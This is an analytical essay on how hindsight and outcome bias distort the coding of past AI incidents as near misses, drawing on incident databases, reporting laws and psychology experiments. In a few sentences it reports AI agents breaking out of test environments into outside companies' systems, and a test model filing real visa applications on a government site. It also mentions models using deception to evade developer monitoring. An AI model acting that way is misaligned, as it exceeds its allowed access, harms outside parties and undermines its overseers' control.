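# Hindsight bias when coding past AI incidents as near misses

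## What it means to call a past AI failure a near miss

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm but didn't. Safety investigators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine collect reports of near misses, and analysts now apply the label to AI failures that hurt nobody but easily could have. The label is a claim about something that never happened, usually made months or years after the failure. Such claims are easy to get wrong, and the errors matter because near misses may be the best available evidence about disasters that have not happened yet.

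### Incidents, databases and coding

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or, under some definitions, to harm that nearly occurred. Incident databases collect such events from public sources. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, held more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The database's editors attach news articles, court filings and other documents to a numbered record and briefly summarize the event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, call that record "an editorial synthesis" and warn that the editors do not independently establish every fact in it.

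To count or compare the records, a person or a language model has to code them. Coding means assigning each event to categories, such as a type of harm or a level of severity, by written rules. For example, for the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One set of categories in the AI Incident Database includes the field "Harm nearly missed?", and coders chose "unclear/unknown" more often than either "harm caused" or "near miss".

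Coding rules normally limit the coder to what the sources report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, instructs the coder to record "what the material says occurred, not what it says could occur", and to support every label with a verbatim passage. A near-miss label fits such a rule badly because it depends on what could have occurred. If a newspaper reports that a car nearly hit someone, "nearly" is already the reporter's estimate of that.

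*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the categories with a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, the paper calls it a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss. If the car crosses an empty junction, it is a "harm issue", because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. A harm issue is more commonly called a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not come close to doing so. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own incident monitor, uses "hazard" in roughly this sense.

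The car misreads the same light for the same reason each time, and only the pedestrian's position and reflexes determine which label the event gets. Hoffmann and Frase reserve "near miss" for cases where harm would have followed "had it not been for randomness, luck, or atypical intervention". But it was also luck that the junction was empty, since the car might have hit anyone who was crossing. To distinguish the two cases, a coder has to decide how much of the scene to change in imagination. Having a pedestrian react half a second later is a smaller change than adding a pedestrian who was never there. Hoffmann and Frase draw the line at "imminent" potential for harm, which is sensible but leaves the coder to judge what counts as imminent.

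*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss differently, as any event that could have caused harm but did not. Read literally, this definition also includes the empty junction.

### Why near misses are worth recording

A city that counts only deaths to measure how dangerous red-light failures are may have no cases for years. A short period without deaths could mean that the system is safe, or that it is dangerous and the city has been lucky. If the city also counts near misses, it will have data sooner.

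Near misses also seem to be far more common than serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Both figures come from medicine, and Wei and Heim say only that AI near misses would be similarly valuable if AI followed the same pattern. A ratio like 300 to 1 also depends heavily on the definition, since a count that includes every empty junction will be much larger than a count of pedestrians who had to jump.

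Other industries have long acted on this reasoning. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II rules for banks treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. The AI Incident Database took aviation as its model. Its founders partly credit aviation's continual study of its own failures for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Decades of better safety systems and training also contributed, so the total doesn't show how much of the fall came from near-miss reports.

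*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance. It also names forecasting as a use of incident data that other safety-critical fields have developed and AI has barely begun. Events in 2026 have made these gaps somewhat more urgent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into the systems of outside companies. After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

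*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing. When the model could not load a practice copy of a government form, it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. The case is hard to label because a coder who called it a near miss would have to say what worse outcome could have followed, how close it came to happening, and whether anyone could have seen the danger at the time.

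### Three judgements in one label

Those three questions are present in every near-miss label, though coding schemes rarely ask them separately.

Closeness is how little would have had to change for harm to occur. In the car example, it is the half second by which the car missed the pedestrian.

The second judgement concerns the size of the harm that did not happen. Hoffmann and Frase count any physical injury as harm, even scraped skin, and leave severity and spread to later work. In the red-light example, a car creeping through the junction at walking pace and a car doing sixty can therefore get the same label if a pedestrian jumps clear of each. The label also does not distinguish a fault in one badly calibrated vehicle from a fault in software that a whole fleet shares, where the same low sun could send many cars through red lights on the same evening. Forecasts of disasters depend mostly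 on these differences, so the useful quantity is catastrophic potential, meaning the size and probability of the worst harms that an event could have led to.

The remaining judgement, recognizability, is whether a competent observer could have identified that potential from the information available at the time. It concerns the evidence on the day, whereas closeness and size concern the physical situation, regardless of whether anyone understood it.

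An event can come close to causing harm without being recognizable as a near miss at the time. Suppose the car's AI misreads the red light as green and writes "green" in its log. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb turns back to pick up a dropped glove, and the car goes by. Nobody was watching the signal, so although the harm was about a second away, no one looking at the evidence that evening could have known it.

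If the car instead runs a red light at an empty junction at four in the morning, an engineer reviewing the camera footage can see at once what the same fault would do at rush hour. The danger is easy to recognize, even though nobody was within a hundred metres of the car. The size of the potential harm can vary independently of how close it came to happening and how easy the danger is to recognize. The four o'clock failure may come from a fault across the entire fleet, while in the close call with the glove, the car may have been moving so slowly that the worst likely result was a bruise.

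A single yes-or-no label combines how close an incident came to harm, how bad the harm would have been, and whether anyone could have recognized the danger at the time. Different users need different parts of this. A forecaster estimating how often red-light failures will kill people needs the first two, and can use near misses whether or not anyone noticed them at the time. Someone asking whether the company should have taken its cars off the road needs the third, because a company cannot act on a danger it had no means of seeing. If coders use "near miss" to mean "they should have known", the forecaster loses the unnoticed cases. Using it to mean "it was close" keeps those cases, but a reader may take the label as an accusation that the evidence does not support.

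### The coder works later

The red-light example resembles a real incident that Hoffmann and Frase cite in an endnote. On 14 December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, and a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. Wired's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Runs Red Light in San Francisco* (2016) reported that the car ran the light about three seconds after it turned red, as a pedestrian was stepping into the crosswalk. Uber said that a human had been driving. Worland (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*, reported that the company blamed "human error" and said it had suspended the driver.

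On that account, there was hardly an AI incident to code. The account changed about ten weeks later, after the New York Times obtained internal documents and spoke to two Uber employees. The San Francisco Examiner's *Investigation* (2017) relayed the Times's finding that the car had been driving itself. *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) added that the cars' mapping software was at fault and had missed at least six lights.

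In March 2018, an Uber car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) presented the San Francisco red lights as early evidence of "deep problems" in Uber's programme. Morris had grounds for this, since human drivers had been taking over from Uber's system unusually often compared with its competitors, and some employees had raised safety concerns. But the San Francisco cars missed traffic lights because of their mapping software, whereas in Arizona, according to Hoffmann and Frase, the AI struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. The death is therefore some evidence of how Uber ran its tests, but very little evidence of how close the 2016 car came to hitting anyone.

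A coder working on the case today starts from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 8*, which gathers nine press reports, three from 2016 and six from 2017. At least five of the 2017 reports carry the corrected story, so most of the nine were written by people who already knew that the software was to blame. The same page lists the Arizona death among similar incidents. The record also dates the event to August 2014, more than two years before the earliest report, and lists pedestrians and motorists as harmed, although Wired described no injury. Accounts also differ on who was in danger. Wired wrote of a pedestrian, while the endnote in Hoffmann and Frase describes a near collision with another car. Whether anyone was harmed and who was in danger both bear directly on closeness and size.

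Some of this later knowledge is useful. The 2017 correction shows what the car was actually doing, and a coder who ignored it would blame a careless driver for a software failure. Better facts improve judgements of closeness and size whenever they arrive. But the correction can mislead a coder judging recognizability, because a member of the public in December 2016 had only the video and Uber's denial. Uber's engineers may have known more, though neither Morris nor the Examiner gives a date on which they found the fault. The coder therefore has to use the correction when judging closeness and size but set it aside when judging recognizability, working from a file that mixes what was known at the time with what was learned later.

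Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make when judging past events. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely or more foreseeable than one would have without knowing that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

In the Uber case, a coder with hindsight bias reads the December 2016 reports knowing about the later death in Arizona, and concludes that anyone watching the dashcam video should have foreseen a death. Outcome bias would affect the coder's judgment of Uber's October 2017 decision to put one safety monitor in each car instead of two. Employees had objected to the decision, and a coder can fairly count those objections against the company. But a coder who marks the decision down further because of the crash five months later is penalizing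 Uber for bad luck, since nobody making the decision could have known about the crash.

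## How AI incident databases record harm that nearly happened

Hindsight bias and outcome bias affect coding more when the coding rules are loose. The organisations behind the main AI incident databases have written fairly careful, though differing, rules about what counts as harm that nearly happened. They have done much less to record what people knew at the time.

### Three rules for the same events

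The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rule. In version 2 of its editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor recognise "near harm" when an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but an external factor prevented it. That factor must be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that worked as designed normally doesn't count.

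Atherton and McGregor class an event as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam qualifies if a bank employee steps in before the victim transfers the money, as long as sources document both the scam and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it.

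Leaving out cases where a safeguard worked makes sense, because otherwise every automatic braking event could count as a near miss. But the rule also tends to leave out cases where several safeguards failed and only the last one worked, which an engineer would want to know about.

The rule is harder to apply when the safeguard is a person. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows. On that definition, a safety driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car to avoid a pedestrian is arguably part of the system, and the rescue is a safeguard working as designed. A passer-by who pulls the pedestrian out of the way is clearly outside it, even though the pedestrian may have come equally close to death in both cases.

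A lawyer who spots an invented citation in a private draft prevents harm much as the bank employee does, but Atherton and McGregor normally treat the draft as a product error or a hazard because it never reached a court or a client. They apply a looser standard to attempted hacking. An attack on a real target can qualify if outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance stopped it, although a blocked probe alone is not enough.

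Under the rule that Hoffmann and Frase set for CSET in 2023, an event is a near miss if randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented the harm, whether or not the rescuer belonged to the system. If a safety driver is looking at her phone and happens to glance up in time, that is probably luck under CSET's rule, and so a near miss, but it may still be a safeguard that worked under the AI Incident Database's rule.

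The two organisations also use the word "issue" differently. Hoffmann and Frase treat near misses as a subset of harm issues. The AI Incident Database groups near harms with incidents and keeps "issue" for hazards that have not yet led to a qualifying event. A researcher comparing the number of issues under each scheme would therefore include near misses in only the first count.

The OECD has no near-miss category. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to harm and a hazard as one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The hazard class therefore includes everything short of harm, however close the harm came.

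The table applies the three rules to four events. Entries marked "likely" apply a rule to an event that the rule's publisher does not discuss in those terms.

| Event | Atherton and McGregor | Hoffmann and Frase | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear | Near harm (likely) | Near miss | Hazard (likely) |
| A car runs a red light at an empty junction | Unclear | Harm issue | Hazard (likely) |
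| A worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot | Near harm | Near miss (likely) | Hazard (likely) |
| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Harm issue (likely) | Hazard (likely) |

The AI Incident Database's rules leave it unclear whether the empty junction case counts as an incident, because two parts of the guide support different answers. The guide ordinarily counts an unsafe manoeuvre by a self-driving car as an incident. But its general rule for near harm requires something external to have prevented the harm, and at an empty junction there was nobody to protect. An editor could call the absence of pedestrians an external factor, but then almost any malfunction in a quiet place would qualify.

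The database's basic record of an event doesn't separate harm from near harm. Editors enter people who were harmed and people who were nearly harmed in the same field, which probably explains why the record of Uber's red-light incident includes pedestrians and motorists.

### CSET's count of 2021

CSET's earlier scheme, from 2021, did separate near misses from actual harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results for 100 incidents. Coders classified 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear or unknown.

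The 44 unclear cases make it hard to say how common near misses were. Coders could choose harm, near miss or unclear, but had no option for a hazard. They may therefore have coded an empty-junction case as "unclear", along with incidents that had thin reports or disputed harm. Near misses made up between 15% of the sample, if none of the 44 was a near miss, and 59%, if all of them were.

The severity scale caused a different problem because every level above "negligible" combined actual and near harm. The "severe" level, for example, covered events in which a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, and events in which they almost did. One argument for this is that a rating that includes near harm reflects catastrophic potential better than a count of injuries does. But a search for severe incidents returns deaths and near-deaths together, and users can separate them with the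 near-miss field only where the coder gave a clear answer.

Coders also seem to have applied the scale inconsistently. The page lists eight incidents in which people died, and by the scale's definitions each should be rated severe or critical (the highest level). Yet only six of the 99 ratings listed are severe. Even if the one incident without a listed rating was critical, coders must have rated at least one fatal incident lower or "unclear". Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, so mistakes about near-deaths were presumably more common.

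### What the 2023 taxonomy changed

CSET's replacement added the missing option for cases like the empty junction. For tangible harm (injury, financial loss or physical damage), coders now recorded whether the harm had occurred, was imminent, or was possible but not imminent.

Coders also had to break the judgement into steps. According to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they first assessed the harm and its imminence without considering whether AI was involved. Separate fields covered the presence of an AI system, its link to the outcome, and whether there was a specific victim who could in principle be identified. Coders assigned an overall level of AI harm only after these steps. If two coders disagree about a near miss, a reader can look for the step where their answers differed.

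In exchange, the new taxonomy gave up a severity scale and a near-miss level for intangible harms such as discrimination, misinformation and rights violations. Hoffmann and Frase dropped the distinction between actual and potential intangible harm because the line was less clear and news reports often lacked the detail to draw it. If a company withdrew a discriminatory hiring tool the day before its launch, coders could not have marked the case as an intangible near miss.

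Their experience with annotators supports that caution. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI camera, which was supposed to follow the ball, kept following a referee's bald head. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. People who disagree about whether harm occurred are also unlikely to agree about whether it nearly occurred.

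The taxonomy covers only part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with these classifications. CSET reported nearly 300 for the whole project, which ran from June 2022 to June 2024. Even the higher figure is at most a quarter of the incidents in the database by 2025. None of the incidents from 2025 and 2026, including those in which AI agents broke out of test environments, has a CSET label for imminence.

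There is no published near-miss count to compare with the 15 from the earlier scheme. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* break incidents down by sector, autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, but not by how imminent the harm was. They show that 21 of 28 transport incidents met CSET's definition of AI harm. That definition includes actual injuries, near misses and more distant hazards, so we can't tell from the figure how many were near misses.

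The charts also don't include an agreement rate, although the data to calculate one should exist. Two annotators classified each incident independently before a peer review. The AI Incident Database lists annotators' labels under separate headings, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, and offers its full contents for download. A researcher could therefore compare the annotators' answers on whether harm was imminent. That comparison would be more useful here than the agreement figures other projects have published, which all measure something else.

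### Coding by language model

Classifying incidents by hand is slow, and language models now do much of it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the pipeline behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which processes the whole AI Incident Database. The pipeline sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. In the first call the model summarised the reports, identified the harms they described and classified the type of risk. In the second it rated the severity of those harms.

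For the second call, the model received only structured information about the reported harms. Mylius left out the original articles' commentary because it had contributed to misclassifications. This is sensible for rating harm that occurred, but a journalist's remark that a car "nearly" killed someone could easily count as commentary, and the model rating severity would then not receive it.

The current MIT AI Incident Tracker rates 13 categories of harm. Its lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a second would therefore probably get the same rating for physical harm as a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Under CSET's 2021 scale, the same car could have been rated "severe", alongside cars that killed someone. A forecaster who treats either rating as a measure of danger will miss near-deaths in the tracker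 or count them as deaths in the older data.

The tracker's accuracy seems to have improved, but the evidence is thin. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the tracker's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. Some ratings were much further off, partly because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. The tracker's operators now say that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, with an article to follow. It is hard to judge that standard without a figure for how often two experts agree. The comparison also concerns classifications built around reported harm, and a model could match experts on those but still be poor at spotting near misses.

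The OECD also uses language models to decide whether an event is an incident or a hazard. As the OECD described the process in 2025, one model filters out news events that seem unrelated, and a larger one sorts the rest. The models then classify each news article about the event separately, and the event gets the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard because two of its three articles read like reports of a hazard.

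This vote could remove real harm from the record. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a cyclist broke a wrist while swerving to avoid a self-driving car, and two national outlets mention only that the car ran a red light. If the models label each article by what it reports, the event is classified as a hazard because two of the three outlets left out the injury.

### What the agreement figures measure

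*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people agree about harm that may not have happened. The researchers coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. A case qualified if a child had plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible worst-case risk of it. The coders added a "worst-case" flag when the reports could not confirm that harm had fully materialised.

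Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing their answers. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement with statistics that correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The coders scored 0.73 on the category of harm, 0.67 on the type of failure that led to it, and 0.58 on the worst-case flags. The two higher figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, for which the usual standard is above 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 to 0.80 for tentative ones. The figure for the flags is a related statistic, Cohen's kappa:

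$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance.

Two coders can reach a kappa of 0.58 and still disagree about many of the cases that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each coder flagged 30 of the 150 incidents. Chance alone would make them agree 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that they agreed on 130 incidents, or 87%. But 110 of those would be incidents that neither coder flagged. They would have only 20 flags in common, so a third of the worst cases on each coder's list would be missing from the other's.

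Jiao and colleagues therefore treat the flags as indicative. The flags also differ from near-miss labels, because a worst-case flag marks doubt about whether harm occurred, whereas a coder who calls something a near miss is normally confident that it did not. Near misses may well be harder to agree on, because the coder also has to judge how close the harm came to happening. The 0.73 for harm categories is even less relevant, because two coders can agree that a threatened harm was physical and still disagree about whether it almost happened.

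Harm codes can also leave out harm that nearly happened, as in one case that Jiao and colleagues work through. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a loss of rights and freedoms instead of physical harm, because nobody was injured. That is accurate, but it doesn't record that sending armed police to confront a child over a supposed gun could have ended in a shooting.

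CSET's 2021 field would have posed the same problem, since coders had to choose between "harm caused" and "near miss". An incident can cause modest harm and come close to causing much worse. Coders who can give only one answer will tend to record the modest harm, so a search for near misses will not find the incident.

### What companies must report by law

Most of these databases depend on news coverage. Reports that companies must file with governments could eventually provide better evidence, but the laws requiring them mostly leave out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions.

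Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". These are:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for the infrastructure cases, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. The list covers only events that have already happened. If an AI system nearly causes a power grid blackout and an engineer prevents it, the near-blackout alone does not trigger the duty.

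California's SB 53 covers slightly more. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

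The fourth kind requires no harm. A developer has to report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception does not count. To judge whether the increase is material, the developer has to estimate how much more dangerous the situation became even though nothing bad followed, which is much the same problem that incident coders face.

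Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to incidents that fit one of the four definitions, so some close calls don't have to be reported. For example, state officials considered the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face to be below the reporting threshold.

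New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. In both states, an event that caused no harm is now reportable mainly if it involves deception by a model. Official files may therefore contain some well-documented cases of deceptive models but very few of the ordinary close calls that aviation regulators collect.

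Sidhu and colleagues cite a CSET proposal to require companies to report near misses and incidents of every severity. The main objection is the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports. But a wider duty would help anyone studying hindsight, because a report filed within 15 days records what the company said it knew, before most later events could influence its account.

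### Recovering what people knew at the time

None of these databases' published field lists includes recognizability or an evidence cut-off date, which is the date of the latest information a coder may use. A coder can therefore label a 2016 event in 2026 without recording which later facts influenced the label.

The OECD's proposed reporting standard would not change this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory and has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. There is no separate level for near misses. The date of the first known occurrence is optional. The submitter can give a role and affiliation, but there is no field for what anyone knew before the event.

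One field in CSET's 2023 taxonomy records whether an incident occurred in a domain where one could expect harm. Annotators judged this using eight questions about the setting, such as whether physical objects were involved, whether the system was in use, and whether the event was a controlled test. Because the field describes a type of setting, the answer would probably be "yes" for almost any self-driving car on a public road, whether or not anyone could have noticed the particular fault.

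In their guidance for the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor list hindsight bias among common editorial errors. They describe it as treating a later recall, verdict or disclosure as though it showed that the risk had been obvious at the time. They tell editors to preserve the chronology and to distinguish what was known at each stage, but editors have no dedicated field for this. Editors can add dated notes about later corrections, investigations or disclosures, but these notes are always optional.

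Publication dates are more dependable. Editors enter one for every report attached to an incident, so a later coder can choose a cut-off date and set aside everything published after it. In the Uber case, a cut-off at the end of 2016 would leave three of the nine reports, all published before the story changed. The coder could judge recognizability from those three and use all nine to judge closeness and size.

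One weakness of this method is that publication dates show when the public could have learned something, which may be long after the company did. Web articles can also change after publication, and editors may copy the text years later. The form includes the retrieval date, so a coder can at least spot a 2016 article that an editor saved in 2021. According to CSET, the database launched in November 2020, so its files on earlier events were compiled afterwards.

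Titles and summaries are a bigger problem than the reports because editors write them with access to the whole file. A coder who reads the summary first therefore knows the outcome before reading the reports. The guide also allows editors to build a record from the best available source even when it is not the earliest. Highly ranked sources, such as regulators' notices and court filings, often appear long after the event.

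The incident date can also be misleading. When editors cannot establish when an event happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source. The record then doesn't show how long the event went undiscovered. In the Uber file, by contrast, the incident date is so early that a coder who kept only reports published by then would have nothing to read.

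Mandatory reports may help show what companies knew. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template has separate entries for an incident's start, end and detection dates. A detection date could show that a company knew about a fault weeks before the public did. However, the Commission has not formally defined these dates. The template is also for serious incidents, so it will rarely cover a near miss.

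The OECD's monitor comes closest to having an evidence cut-off, although it was designed to follow the news. The OECD runs its pipeline every day on events from one to four days earlier, and adds articles to an event for only four days. A model writes the summary and other details from three articles when the event enters the monitor, so the record of a new event contains little that anyone learned later. The OECD is also applying the method to events from before November 2024, and for those the model's training data may already include what happened next.

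Such an early cut-off keeps out most hindsight, but it can also make the record wrong. Four days after Uber's car ran the red light, the public account was still that a human driver had made a mistake. A record based on that account would have been wrong about what the car did, and a monitor working to the OECD's timetable might have left the event out altogether because it appeared to involve no AI failure. The later correction might not have helped, since the OECD warns that its system is likely to misclassify articles arriving after the four-day window as a separate event.

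## How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Coders usually learn how an incident ended from the title of its file. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome affects judgement, mostly by giving students a short account of an event and telling only some of them the ending. Knowing the ending changes how likely people think it was and how harshly they judge whoever was in charge. The effect on likelihood is well known, but it is smaller on average than readers might expect.

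### Two biases and their parts

Hindsight bias distorts judgements of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias distorts judgements of the decision behind it. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes two ways that knowing the outcome can make a decision look worse. The judge may assign the outcome a higher probability, or may rate the decision lower even when the exact odds are known. Both can happen at once, so a reviewer can exaggerate the risk that a company took and also blame it for bad luck. Hindsight bias is the more direct threat to near-miss labelling, which mainly requires judging probabilities. Outcome bias matters once "near miss" starts to mean that somebody should have acted.

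In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three levels. In memory distortion, people misremember their own earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict events ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for separating the three is still sparse.

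Memory distortion is mostly not a problem for a coder who made no prediction before the event, because there is no prediction to misremember. It could still affect a coder who followed the story at the time or who revisits a label from an earlier round of coding. The other two levels, inevitability and foreseeability, apply to anyone who reads the file. A coder who believes that a crash had to happen will find it hard to take seriously the small changes that would have prevented it, and closeness depends on those changes. Foreseeability affects recognizability, but here the coder has to judge what other people could have seen, and may do so by asking what seems obvious now.

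In what Roese and Vohs call the memory design, people make a prediction, learn the result and then try to recall what they predicted. In the hypothetical design, one group judges an event without knowing how it ended, and another group knows the ending but tries to answer as if it did not. Experiments with the hypothetical design are the relevant ones here because coders are in the same position as the second group.

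Roese and Vohs also suggest that people who had some control over a bad result tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. They offer this to reconcile conflicting studies, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it holds for AI incidents, a company reporting on its own incident will tend to understate how visible the danger was, and an outside coder will tend to overstate it.

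### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard hypothetical design comes from a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage on that war described the Gurkas as few but brave, and the British as struggling even to find them in the mountains.

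One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage. Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won.

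Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons across the events and groups of students, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely than those who had read no ending. Three of the four endings for each event were false, but reading a false ending also made students think that outcome more likely.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, compared with 4.28 among students given no ending and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won. A coder looking for early warnings of a fatal crash could easily make a similar error, treating one employee's complaint about the braking software as crucial and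 dismissing twenty complaints about other things as noise.

In his second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a third, with 94 students, those who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who did not. The third task is closest to judging recognizability, because the students had to guess what someone with less information would have thought.

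| Task | Comparisons in which the reported outcome seemed likelier | Average rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how likely each outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if you did not know the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what others who did not know it answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

Telling students to ignore the ending removed little of the effect, and the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Most students either did not notice that the ending had influenced them or could not undo its influence.

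Fischhoff attributes the bias to people absorbing an outcome into everything else they know about an event, so quickly that they don't notice the change. He compares working back from a known outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that someone coming from the entrance could have taken. Roese and Vohs add that the bias grows when people can tell a coherent causal story about the outcome. Incident files often contain such a story, because the summary of a finished case explains what failed and why. In the Uber case, the public learned of the explanation, faulty mapping software, more than two months after the car ran the light.

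The probabilities in Fischhoff's experiments were much higher than those that matter for disasters. Students who had read no ending gave the least likely outcome he tested an average probability of 6.3%, while the chance that a given AI failure ends in catastrophe may be far below 1%. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave that outcome on average, and the proportional effect was larger for unlikely outcomes. The average estimate for one outcome of the Atlanta near-riot rose from 11.2% to 30.6%. The experiments don't show whether this pattern continues below 6%. If it does, hindsight will distort estimates for rare catastrophes by a large factor but only a few percentage points.

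### How large hindsight bias is

Later researchers usually report the size of the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If $d$ is 0.4 and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who knows the outcome will give it the higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

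Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) reran his second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, gives the average size of that effect as 0.60. The same page lists two failed replications. One is *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025), which ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

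The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, also found no significant difference. Both studies looked for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression, so they may come from one project and be weaker evidence than two independent failures. Still, the gap between 0.60 and 0.12 is wide for what should be the same experiment, so groups of coders may differ in how strongly they show the bias.

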